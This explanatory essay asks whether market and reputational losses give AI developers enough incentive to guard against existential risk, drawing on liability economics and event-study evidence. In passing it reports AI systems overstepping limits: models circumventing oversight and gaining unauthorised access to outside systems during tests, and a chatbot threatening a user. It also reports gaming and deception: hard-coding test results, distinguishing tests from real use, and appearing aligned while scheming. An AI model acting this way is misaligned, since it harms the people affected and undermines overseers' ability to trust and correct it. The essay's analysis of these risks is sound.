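# Whether reputational and commercial losses are an adequate proxy for existential danger from advanced AI

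## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) lose customers, investors and goodwill when their systems fail in public. Some people argue that fear of these losses will make developers careful enough to avoid even the technology's worst outcomes, including human extinction. Others doubt that a company's losses are closely related to that danger.

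AI failures vary enormously in scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, recounts that an early version of one leading chatbot sent a user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". A message like that embarrasses the company, which apologises, changes the product and carries on. The report also covers AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control. A software update does not fix that kind of failure, because regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

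The question is whether the care companies take to avoid embarrassing chatbots, and the lost business that follows, is also enough to avoid a system that ends human control.

### The danger

Existential danger, or existential risk, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the usual definition, an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom counts even horrible events such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

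Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that society survives, and it covers far more outcomes than existential risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, counting a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale by late 2030 if companies and governments add no further precautions against AI risks. Most harms of that size would leave humanity's long-run prospects intact, along with courts, customers and stock exchanges, so an argument about commercial losses has to distinguish catastrophic risk from existential risk.

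The two routes to existential danger that come up most often are loss of control and extreme misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three things: AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability harmfully, and people deploying them where they have the opportunity. In extreme misuse, people use AI for purposes such as building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

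On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control. Some of those abilities have since become harder to dismiss. In October 2026, Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time), published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company told investors that models were getting better at circumventing oversight, and that four of its own had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found no evidence that the four models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

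Experts disagree widely about the size of the danger, and the published figures measure slightly different things. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so some researchers must have given very high numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

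Language models' estimates of existential risk vary far less than the experts' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the survey's question, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The estimates may be close only because the models learned from similar text.

### The losses

Commercial loss means all the money that a failure costs a company, including fines, damages, repairs, lost sales and more expensive financing. The reputational penalty is the part of this loss that arises because others become less willing to deal with the company. The finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff measures it as the expected fall in the present value of future cash flows caused by lower sales and higher contracting costs.

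*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin of companies that falsified their accounts, shows how to separate the parts of a loss. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. The study attributes about a quarter of that loss to investors learning what the company had really been worth, and just under 9% of it to expected legal penalties. Only the remaining two-thirds is a reputational penalty, although a company deciding how careful to be has reason to fear the legal penalties too.

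Market discipline is the pressure to take care that comes from customers, investors, staff and business partners, who have something to withhold, rather than from the law. A third party is someone harmed who is not a customer, investor or business partner of the company, and so has no business to take elsewhere. An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The people in the images bear psychological and social costs that are not included in the cost of developing the product.

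Anthropic's prospectus shows how accounting for a company's losses differs from accounting for harm to everyone else. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that it presents harms as possible losses for Anthropic. It does not estimate the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. As Chakravorti acknowledges, a prospectus is meant to tell investors what could go wrong for them.

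### A measure or an incentive

A proxy is a quantity that people watch or act on in place of another that is harder to measure. Commercial loss is an attractive proxy because cancelled contracts and falling share prices are easy to see, while existential danger cannot be measured directly. But proxies can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI training experiment in which feedback made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

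Commercial loss might serve as a measure of danger or as an incentive for precaution. If it worked as a measure, a company could locate the danger by looking at its potential losses, because the models and uses that threatened the largest losses would also be the ones that most threatened humanity. If it worked as an incentive, the company would spend on precaution, whether or not anyone there could say which danger the money was reducing.

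A company's losses could measure danger perfectly and still give it too little incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the loss a company faces from each of its models is always one-thousandth of the harm that the model might do. The company could use those losses to rank its models by danger correctly, but it would still spend far too little on safety because it would bear only a thousandth of the harm.

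Losses could also be a poor measure of existential danger and still give companies a good incentive to guard against it. A company afraid of scandal might test every model for months, restrict access to it and have people check what it does. Those precautions could hold back a dangerous system as well as an offensive one, even if nobody at the company had connected lost business with loss of control. But this only works where the same precaution serves both purposes. A filter against offensive language does nothing about a system that can deceive its overseers. If a company uses expected losses to decide which precautions to fund, it can spend an adequate budget on the wrong ones.

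Companies sometimes lose business or reputation because they acted cautiously. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and designating it a national security risk. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. A company that measured danger by its losses would have to conclude that restricting military use was one of the more dangerous things it did.

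### The basic model

Economists have a standard way of stating the incentive question. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) models someone whose activity might injure strangers and who can spend money to make an accident less likely. The model is as follows, with the notation changed to suit AI companies.

A company spends an amount s on precaution. The chance of disaster, p(s), falls as s rises, though each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. If the disaster happens, the company itself loses L, its commercial loss. It therefore chooses the s that makes this sum as small as possible:

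s + p(s)L

The disaster also does a total amount of harm, H, counting everybody. Society does best with the s that minimises

s + p(s)H

The company stops spending on precaution when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar. If p(s) is the chance of disaster when the company spends s, and L is the company's loss in a disaster, it stops where −p′(s)L = 1. The best stopping point for society is where −p′(s)H = 1, with H the total harm. If L equals H, these points are the same, which is Shavell's case for liability law. Injurers who must pay for the whole harm will take the best level of care out of self-interest. If L is smaller than H, the company stops too early.

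For the incentive to be adequate, L has to lead to about the same s as H would, but it does not have to equal H. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of disaster by d. The company buys it if dL is greater than c, and society wants it if dH is greater than c. A cheap and very effective precaution meets both conditions even when L is a small fraction of H. The incentive fails for precautions that cost between dL and dH, which society wants but the company will not buy.

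"About the same" needs care, because similar safety budgets can leave very different levels of danger. Suppose that each extra million dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. Then the best level of spending rises only with the logarithm of the loss at stake, while the danger left over is inversely proportional to that loss. If H is a hundred times L, a company that spends anything on safety leaves the chance of disaster a hundred times higher than society would choose, even though society's preferred budget may be much less than a hundred times the company's.

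Precaution can also mean waiting, or not building a system at all. Shavell distinguishes how much of a risky activity people do from how carefully they do it. He shows that injurers who do not pay for the harm that remains after reasonable care will do too much of the activity, so a careful developer can still build too many dangerous systems.

Nobody can put a convincing price on H when the harm is extinction, but the model requires only a judgement about whether L would lead the company to spend roughly as much on precautions as H would. It also doesn't require agreement on how likely disaster is. If no precaution could be worth its cost even with H counted in full, neither the company nor society should spend anything, and the incentive is trivially adequate. Otherwise, the gap between L and H can leave spending too low, whether the chance of disaster is 3% or 25%.

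*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing businesses. It concerns harms such as toxicity, malicious use and misinformation. In the model, the provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the market as a whole, because it does not receive the full value of the improvement.

### Five tests

The simple model assumes that the company knows how p responds to spending, that somebody makes it bear L, and that no competitor is waiting to overtake it. Five questions make those assumptions explicit. Good answers to some do not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, even a rich company with attentive customers has no reason to fear a loss that nobody will be there to impose.

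1. **Whose harm counts?** L includes harm to people who can take their business or money elsewhere, plus whatever the law makes the company pay to others. The test is how much of H falls outside both. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers and governments.

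2. **How large can the loss be?** Someone who owns too little to pay for the harm they might cause is judgment-proof, and the part they cannot pay does not deter them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports little evidence of this problem in its traditional form among major AI developers. Anthropic's prospectus, on the other hand, warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

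3. **Is anyone left to impose the loss?** Customers leave, investors sell and courts award damages after a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) dismisses liability that depends on the existential event itself, since nobody would be alive to pay.

4. **Can people see the danger?** A company and the people it deals with can respond only to what they know about. Sometimes they may get a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. They may also get no warning, and Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so that dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

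5. **What do rivals do?** Precaution takes time, and a less careful competitor may use that time to win customers. Rivals also have a shared reputation, the standing of the whole industry, which one member's failure can damage for all. That gives each of them a reason to want the others to be careful, and a temptation to leave the expense to them.

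## The case that market losses will keep AI developers careful

Most people who put their hopes in market incentives for AI safety defend only part of the argument. Together, the parts make a case with five premises:

1. When an AI system fails, people notice, and they can tell which company made it.
2. Customers and investors respond by taking their business and money elsewhere.
3. They respond more strongly the more danger the failure reveals.
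4. Developers see this coming and pay for precautions before anything goes wrong.
5. The precautions that prevent ordinary failures also prevent the worst ones.

If all five hold, a developer that cares only about money will still take enough care to avoid existential disaster.

The first four premises explain why a company would stop its chatbot from threatening users. The fifth extends that care to disasters that have never happened and so have never driven away any company's customers. The argument also depends heavily on the third premise, because customers have to react to the danger a failure reveals, however embarrassing or dull the failure is. A chatbot's insult and a model's attempt to copy itself off its developer's computers might make equally bad headlines. If they also cost the developer the same amount of money, the developer has no financial reason to work harder on the second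 problem.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require developers to be public-spirited or regulators to understand the technology as well as developers do.

### Why a seller protects its reputation

The economic theory behind the argument comes from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They asked what stops a seller from promising high quality and delivering low quality when no court will enforce the promise. The managers in their model want only wealth and "place no value on honesty per se". Customers can't judge the product until they buy it, but if the seller cheats one customer, all the others hear about it and stop buying.

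The threat of losing customers is not enough by itself to keep sellers honest. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals push the price down to cost, so a seller gives up no extra profit by losing future sales and does better to cheat once and leave. Customers who understand this refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so nobody sells anything better.

Klein and Leffler's solution is a premium, the price minus the cost of producing high quality. A seller that earns a premium on its sales has something to lose. In simplified form, it stays honest if

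premium / r ≥ saving

Here the premium is the yearly total, r is the annual interest rate, and the saving is the one-off gain from cutting quality. Dividing the premium by r gives the present value of receiving it every year forever.

Suppose the premium is 20 a year, the interest rate is 10% and cutting quality would save 50. The premium is worth 20 / 0.1 = 200 today, so the seller would lose more than it gained by cheating, and it keeps its promise. A seller desperate for cash might discount the future at 50% a year. The same income would then be worth only 40 to it, and it would cheat.

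The full condition in the paper also allows a cheating seller to expand its output, since it is selling goods that are cheap to make at a high price. Klein and Leffler find that a large enough premium will usually still keep the seller honest. At an interest rate of 5%, such a premium exists as long as cheating would not increase the seller's output by more than 20 times its honest level.

In the model, newcomers attracted by the premium can't undercut it, because customers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Newcomers instead spend money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising or a shopfront built around one brand. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral.

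Frontier developers also have a great deal of value at stake. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion by late November 2026. Two months earlier, Karpf (2026) had written in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. Most of the $1 trillion must therefore come from profits that investors expect in the future, and Anthropic could lose much of that value if customers stopped trusting it.

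The model is generous in assuming that every customer learns about the cheating. Let q be the chance that cutting corners leads to a visible failure that people trace to the company. The condition becomes

q × premium / r ≥ saving

If q is 0.1, the expected loss falls from 200 to 20, which is less than the saving of 50, so the company cuts the corner. With these numbers, it does so whenever q is below 0.25. The threshold is the same for a company that cuts the same corner every year, because each year it weighs the same saving against the same chance of losing its later premiums. To stop the company from cutting the corner when q is 0.1, customers would have to pay it a premium of 50 a year instead of 20.

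Klein and Leffler's argument also requires that the seller have no known closing date. If everyone knows which year a company will close, no premium can keep it honest in that year, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers then won't pay for quality that year, so the company has no reason to be honest the year before, and so on back to the start. An unknown closing date does not have this effect.

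### The evidence from ordinary products

Consumers sometimes punish dangerous products severely. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) collect examples in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. After seven people died from contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, its market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Safety can also attract customers. Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft, largely because it fitted them with parachutes that could lower the whole plane to the ground.

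Polinsky and Shavell use these cases to question whether the law needs to make manufacturers pay for harm to their customers. Suppose a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of accident losses. Customers who understand the risk will pay $25 more for a saw with a guard, so the manufacturer will fit one without the threat of a lawsuit. Liability then adds legal costs but little safety. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found that product liability had not measurably improved their safety.

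This supports the optimistic case, although regulators were also watching many of those products, so the result can't be credited to markets alone. Polinsky and Shavell expect market forces to work best for products that sell in large numbers. Journalists are eager to report a fault that affects tens of thousands of people, and large companies have more sales to lose and tend to plan further ahead. The most popular AI models fit that description well.

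Two details in the examples are less encouraging. Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a US government study later blamed the drivers. The company lost sales because of what people believed about the danger, which may have been wrong. Tylenol had recovered to 24% of the market by the end of 1982, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. When customers return, the loss is smaller than in Klein and Leffler's model, where they never do.

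Polinsky and Shavell say that the market's response weakens, and sales might not fall at all, when harms are small, rare, concealed or hard to trace, or when they appear many years after people use the product. Delay matters even if discovery is certain. In the example above, losing the premiums from 15 years on costs the company only about 48 in today's money, which is less than the 50 it saves.

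### The argument applied to AI

*If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (Belfield, 2023) made the argument about customers shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, noted that OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for content its rules forbade. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had passed 100 million users without the company having to withdraw it.

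Belfield's advice was to "Put in the work, get the reward." A company can't make money from a model it has taken offline. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because the model made up academic papers, and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours of racist and inflammatory statements.

These comparisons can't establish that ChatGPT succeeded because it was safer. Belfield also credits its interface and word of mouth, and the products differed in other ways. The failures were also extremely visible. Anyone could read what Tay had written and see that Microsoft had made it, so q was close to 1. Belfield also expected that regulation would soon require safety testing, so the argument doesn't rely on profit alone.

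Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Want to win the AGI race?*, addresses existential danger much more directly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner claims that the main obstacle to selling AGI could be alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, and asks whether anyone would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

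The pressure comes from society as a whole, including governments, journalists, employees and company boards. Aschenbrenner compares it to the early months of covid, when most Americans seemed to be ignoring the virus and then, a few weeks later, went into lockdown. He predicts a similarly clumsy but intense reaction to AGI. A developer that expects this reaction has a commercial reason to work on alignment early, because otherwise it may end up with an extremely expensive model that it can't release.

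This version has an important advantage over Belfield's because the company loses money before the disaster, when it is refused permission or support to go ahead. But much of that pressure comes from law or the threat of law, so it goes beyond market discipline. The pressure also depends on what people believe. Aschenbrenner adds in a footnote that the system need only be "widely believed" to have such a chance of destroying humanity. If most people thought a system was safe, it would meet little resistance, even if it really had a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

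Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that the way his company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. If a company takes visible precautions and still does well, its rivals have a reason to copy them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a commitment to measure the risks of its models as they grow and to tighten protections as the risks increase. He said that Anthropic published the first such policy and the other companies followed within months.

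Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators, which all the developers shared, could also explain why their policies look alike. The evidence that customers reward a reputation for safety is somewhat better. When Anthropic was worth $183 billion, Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big businesses.

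In some of Amodei's other examples, caution cost money. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have seized the moment that made ChatGPT famous but chose to release its own product later, with "real commercial consequences". Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. If these decisions cost Anthropic sales, they are evidence of what its leaders were willing to give up and count slightly against the idea that the market pays for caution.

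Amodei doesn't expect the market alone to keep AI developers careful. Karpf quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei warned that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks more acute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up two months later, proposes principles for AI legislation.

Few customers can inspect a frontier model themselves, but they can rely on people who do it for a living. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, look at four ways this could happen: insurance, auditing, the standards that buyers set for suppliers, and investors' checks before they put in money. Uncertainty about AI's risks, they argue, is already stopping many large companies from adopting it. They put the value of an AI investment, adjusted for risk, at

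E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it might vary), and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose a bank expects a return of 100 from an AI system, with a standard deviation of 80, and its λ is 0.5. The system is worth E(X) − λσ(X) = 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 60 to the bank. If better safeguards cut the standard deviation to 40, the system is worth 80. The bank would pay up to 20 more for the safer system, which gives the developer a reason to build it.

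Insurers could add to this incentive by charging careless companies more. Tomei and colleagues describe a precedent in which owners of commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters responded to higher premiums with improvements such as new roofs. AI is harder to insure because insurers can't easily see how models work and many industries depend on the same few models, which could all fail together.

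The formula counts only the buyer's own expected return, so this kind of discipline can miss harm to anyone else unless somebody deliberately adds it. Tomei and colleagues note that λ is low during periods of hype, so buyers will pay least for safety when they are most excited about AI. They want companies to disclose risks in a standard form, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

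### What customers pay for

The case is strongest for faults that customers run into themselves. Customers want a model that works reliably, follows instructions and doesn't hallucinate (state made-up things as fact). An accountant who has to check every figure gains little from using the model. Klein and Leffler's theory fits these faults well because customers discover a model's quality soon after they buy and can take their next task to another company.

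Wide use also exposes rarer faults. If a fault appears in a fraction f of uses, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A business that uses a model 10,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in ten million uses. Over 100 million uses across all customers, the chance that at least one of them sees it is above 99.99%. A very popular product can therefore have a high q even for faults that most customers never see.

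But this only works for faults that everyday use can trigger. Suppose a model would resist its overseers only if it had a realistic chance of succeeding. Drafting emails would never give it that chance, so the fault would stay hidden however many emails it drafted.

Some ordinary faults resemble the dangerous ones. A commenter in the forum thread *ceselder's shortform* mentions models that hard-code test results. When asked for a program that passes a set of tests, such a model writes one that just prints the expected answers. The customer gets a useless program, and the developer learns that its model will satisfy a check without doing the work. If a much more capable model did the same with its safety tests, the consequences could be far worse. The commenter thinks alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to the commercial use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools.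 This seems plausible, since customers who leave an agent to work alone can't check each step and have to trust it.

The fifth premise requires commercial and existential risks to share precautions as well as faults. Belfield recommends four precautions that OpenAI used for GPT-4: removing harmful material from the training data, training the model on people's judgements of its answers, providing it through the company's own servers so that the company can monitor its use, and employing moderators to catch abuse. Keeping the model on the company's servers could help in an emergency, because the company could cut off a dangerous user or shut the model down. Filtering and moderation could also make it harder to use the model to build weapons.

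Training on people's judgements is less likely to carry over because, as Aschenbrenner points out, it relies on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise a system whose work they don't understand. If a model writes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for anyone to follow, a reviewer can't tell whether the code is safe and so can't teach the model to write safer code. Aschenbrenner expects commercial pressure to force developers to solve this problem, but the methods that made GPT-4 more pleasant to use had not solved it.

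Other companies might sell the precautions that AI developers lack. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep talented staff move companies more than ethics does. Its model is cybersecurity, where a large industry grew up to prevent breaches as they became expensive. *The case for AGI safety products*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that some tools and research would both make AGI safer and earn a profit. The essay uses AGI to mean systems that could carry out safety research projects that would take an expert six months or longer. The author finds the argument less clear for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, where existential danger is probably greatest.

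Even useful safety research has to compete for money inside a company. A commenter in the *ceselder's shortform* thread doubts that AI would be more profitable if developers prevented scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, or studied how models work internally. The same money would probably bring in more if spent on making the model more engaging, more capable or cheaper to run, so a developer could find the safety research worthwhile and still never fund it.

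### Looking safe and being safe

The best-known objection to Belfield and Aschenbrenner came from Akash, a commenter in a forum discussion of *Want to win the AGI race?* Akash agreed that developers have commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing failures, but argued that those reasons push them to make a system appear to do what users want. A system can appear to do this without doing it, or can stop doing it as it becomes more powerful. Akash expected companies to spend heavily on training away visible bad behaviour, and much less on the possibility that a model was deceiving them.

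This is a serious problem for the fifth premise and also weakens the first. Training that removes the visible signs of a fault but not the fault itself makes q smaller. The company keeps its customers and its premium, and people become less likely to discover the fault. Akash worried that developers might fool themselves in the same way, by solving the problems that kept them from selling their systems and concluding that the systems were safe.

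Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner by pointing out that the essay doesn't rely on ordinary customers to detect deception. Governments, campaigners and industry standards could require tests that are harder to fool than customers are. If those tests revealed a badly aligned model, its developer would find it almost impossible to release, however well it behaved in conversation. On this view, someone still has to detect the deception and have the power to stop the release.

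A commenter called deep, replying to Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay on another forum, suggested that the more safety worries restrict what a developer can build or release, the more safety research becomes just another thing it needs in order to deploy a powerful model. Safety funding would then no longer have to compete with capability funding, because the company couldn't sell a powerful model without the safety research.

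Others thought this might happen but weren't confident that it would. One participant in the discussion with Akash gave about a 25% chance that obvious failures would force developers to find alignment methods that keep working on much more capable systems. The same person gave about a 50% chance that alignment would be the main obstacle to deploying AGI, and didn't find covid an encouraging precedent, because the pandemic had made people somewhat more worried about lab leaks, yet scientists were still doing a great deal of dangerous research that makes viruses more harmful or more contagious.

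Aschenbrenner's essay had already allowed for odds like these. He writes in a footnote that if alignment turned out to be a big barrier to deployment in half of all possible futures, that would be enough to make a solution "incredibly commercially valuable". A company could reasonably invest a lot of money on those odds. But in the other half of those futures, it could release the model even if it hadn't found a solution by the time the model was ready.

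## Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Contaminated Tylenol and Odwalla juice harmed the companies' own customers. Other customers could easily imagine being next, and could protect themselves by choosing a different brand. An AI disaster could harm billions of people who have never dealt with the company that caused it. The case for market discipline therefore depends on companies also losing money when they harm people who aren't their customers, and economists have studied for decades whether they do.

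### Why somebody has to be able to leave

People can impose a reputational penalty by trying to avoid a loss of their own, without wanting to punish anybody. Someone who hears about contaminated juice buys another brand, and a lender who hears that a company faked its accounts asks for a higher interest rate.

Suppose a factory poisons a river, harming people downstream who have never bought its goods. Its customers live in another region and the goods are as cheap and reliable as before, so only customers who are angry on other people's behalf have a reason to leave. Investors expect sales to hold up, so the company's market value falls by little more than the fine.

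Customers who fear a disaster that would kill everyone can do little more to protect themselves than people who aren't customers, because changing supplier barely lowers their risk. Suppose a developer has ten million customers and its models carry a 1% chance of killing everybody, a danger that would disappear if all the customers left. If each customer's money supports an equal share of the danger, one departure lowers the chance of disaster by one in a billion. For a customer who values their own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth one cent, so they will stay if the developer's model is even slightly better than its rivals'. Yet if all ten million left together, each would gain safety worth $100,000 at the same valuation.

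A customer who stops taking a contaminated painkiller removes all of their own risk, whatever other customers do. This is why customers' fear works so well to discipline the makers of ordinary products.

### How to measure a lost reputation

Economists estimate reputational penalties with event studies, which compare what a company's shares did when bad news came out with what they would probably have done anyway. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use a standard version:

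abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the return on the company's shares on a given day, and Rₘ is the market's return that day. β is how strongly the shares normally move with the market, and α is the part of their average daily return that the market's movements don't explain. Armour and colleagues estimate α and β from 260 days of prices before the news, then add up the abnormal returns for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after.

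The next step is to take away the costs that have nothing to do with reputation:

reputational penalty = abnormal fall in value − fines and compensation − direct costs

Suppose a company worth $50 billion admits to a dangerous fault. Its α is zero and its β is 1.2. The market falls by 1% over the three days, so the shares would be expected to fall by 1.2%, but they fall by 5%. The abnormal return is −3.8%, which is a loss of $1.9 billion. If investors expect $0.4 billion in fines and compensation and $0.3 billion in repairs, the remaining $1.2 billion is the reputational penalty.

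Because the penalty is whatever remains, any error in the other numbers changes it. If investors expect a fine of $1 billion and the company eventually pays $0.4 billion, the extra $0.6 billion will be counted as lost reputation. Rumours cause the opposite problem, since shares that have already fallen will fall less on the day of the announcement.

### Whom the market protects

Accounting fraud harms investors, who can sell their shares and charge the company more for new capital. Karpoff, Lee and Martin began with all 585 cases of false accounting that US authorities brought between 1978 and 2002. Because the average case took more than four years, they added up the abnormal stock returns from every day on which important news came out. They attributed two-thirds of the resulting losses to reputation. For the 384 companies with enough data, the reputational losses came to $101.5 billion,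 about seven and a half times the legal penalties.

Some of that loss is managers' time and the cost of new financial controls, rather than lost trust in the everyday sense. But the losses were larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises no court would enforce. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this, since customers and suppliers who depend on a company's word have the most to fear when that word proves unreliable.

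The results for pollution are very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost significant market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation.

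Only 148 of the cases had documented penalties. In these cases, Mirova reports, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value and the shares lost an average of 0.62%, so none of the loss was left to attribute to reputation. Some cases first became public when they were settled, and investors may already have known about them by then. Without those cases, reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, but the estimate was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. The losses were larger when the fine was larger, but did not depend on the type of harm or the cleanup cost.

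This sample ends before social media and before many investors took an interest in companies' environmental records, so reputational penalties might have grown since. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the study in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, with one of the original authors on the team. They confirmed the original result. In more recent data, they again found no significant reputational penalty on average, and share prices fell by less than before.

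Armour and colleagues study both kinds of victim within one system of financial regulation. This is a better test than comparing fraudsters with polluters, who differ in many ways besides whom they harm. Between 2001 and early 2011, British regulators normally announced a case only when they had finished it and decided the penalty, and investors rarely sued. The share price therefore reacted to a single announcement, which included the exact size of the fine.

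The authors started with 341 cases. They removed those involving individuals or unlisted companies, and then those in which news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else might have moved the price. In 26 of the remaining 40, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had wronged third parties, for example by doing too little to stop money laundering. The average results, as a percentage of each company's market value, were:

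| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share value | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Change due to reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines on average, but their shares rose slightly, by an amount well within the range of chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing that would upset customers.

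Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the standard error of the third-party estimate is about one percentage point, so the study could easily have missed a reputational penalty of 1% of a company's value. But the gap between the two groups is statistically significant, and it agrees with the evidence on pollution.

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine. The paper's conclusion puts the total loss at nine times fines and compensation combined, but its own figures give a ratio of about six. More important for AI, bigger financial penalties did not go with bigger reputational losses. The main regulator set its fines partly according to how serious the misconduct was, so if the market had also been judging seriousness, reputational losses should have risen with the fines. The case for market discipline depends on customers and investors responding more strongly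 when a failure reveals more danger, and there is no sign of that here.

### When customers are the victims

The market responds unevenly even when a product endangers its buyers. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. They estimated that shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of repairing or replacing the products, a figure economists still cite.

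Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls and found little evidence that shareholders had suffered significant losses. Later, in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan studied 201 American car recalls from 1980 to 2016 and found that the average abnormal return was statistically insignificant over both the five days and the eleven days around the announcement.

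Some recalls do cause manufacturers large losses. *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* (2004) reports that when Firestone tyres were recalled after rollover accidents in Ford Explorers, both Ford and Bridgestone, Firestone's owner, initially lost far more market value than the recall directly cost them. Many recalls concern faults that a garage can fix in an hour, and an average over 201 recalls can hide a few severe losses. But a dangerous fault won't necessarily cause the manufacturer a large loss, even when it threatens the manufacturer's own customers.

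AI companies might face more commercial pressure than polluters do to avoid harming outsiders, because such harm can reveal a fault that also threatens customers. A refinery can poison a river and still sell good petrol, but a model that breaks into a stranger's servers may also misuse the passwords of the business using it. Customers would then have a selfish reason to care about the break-in.

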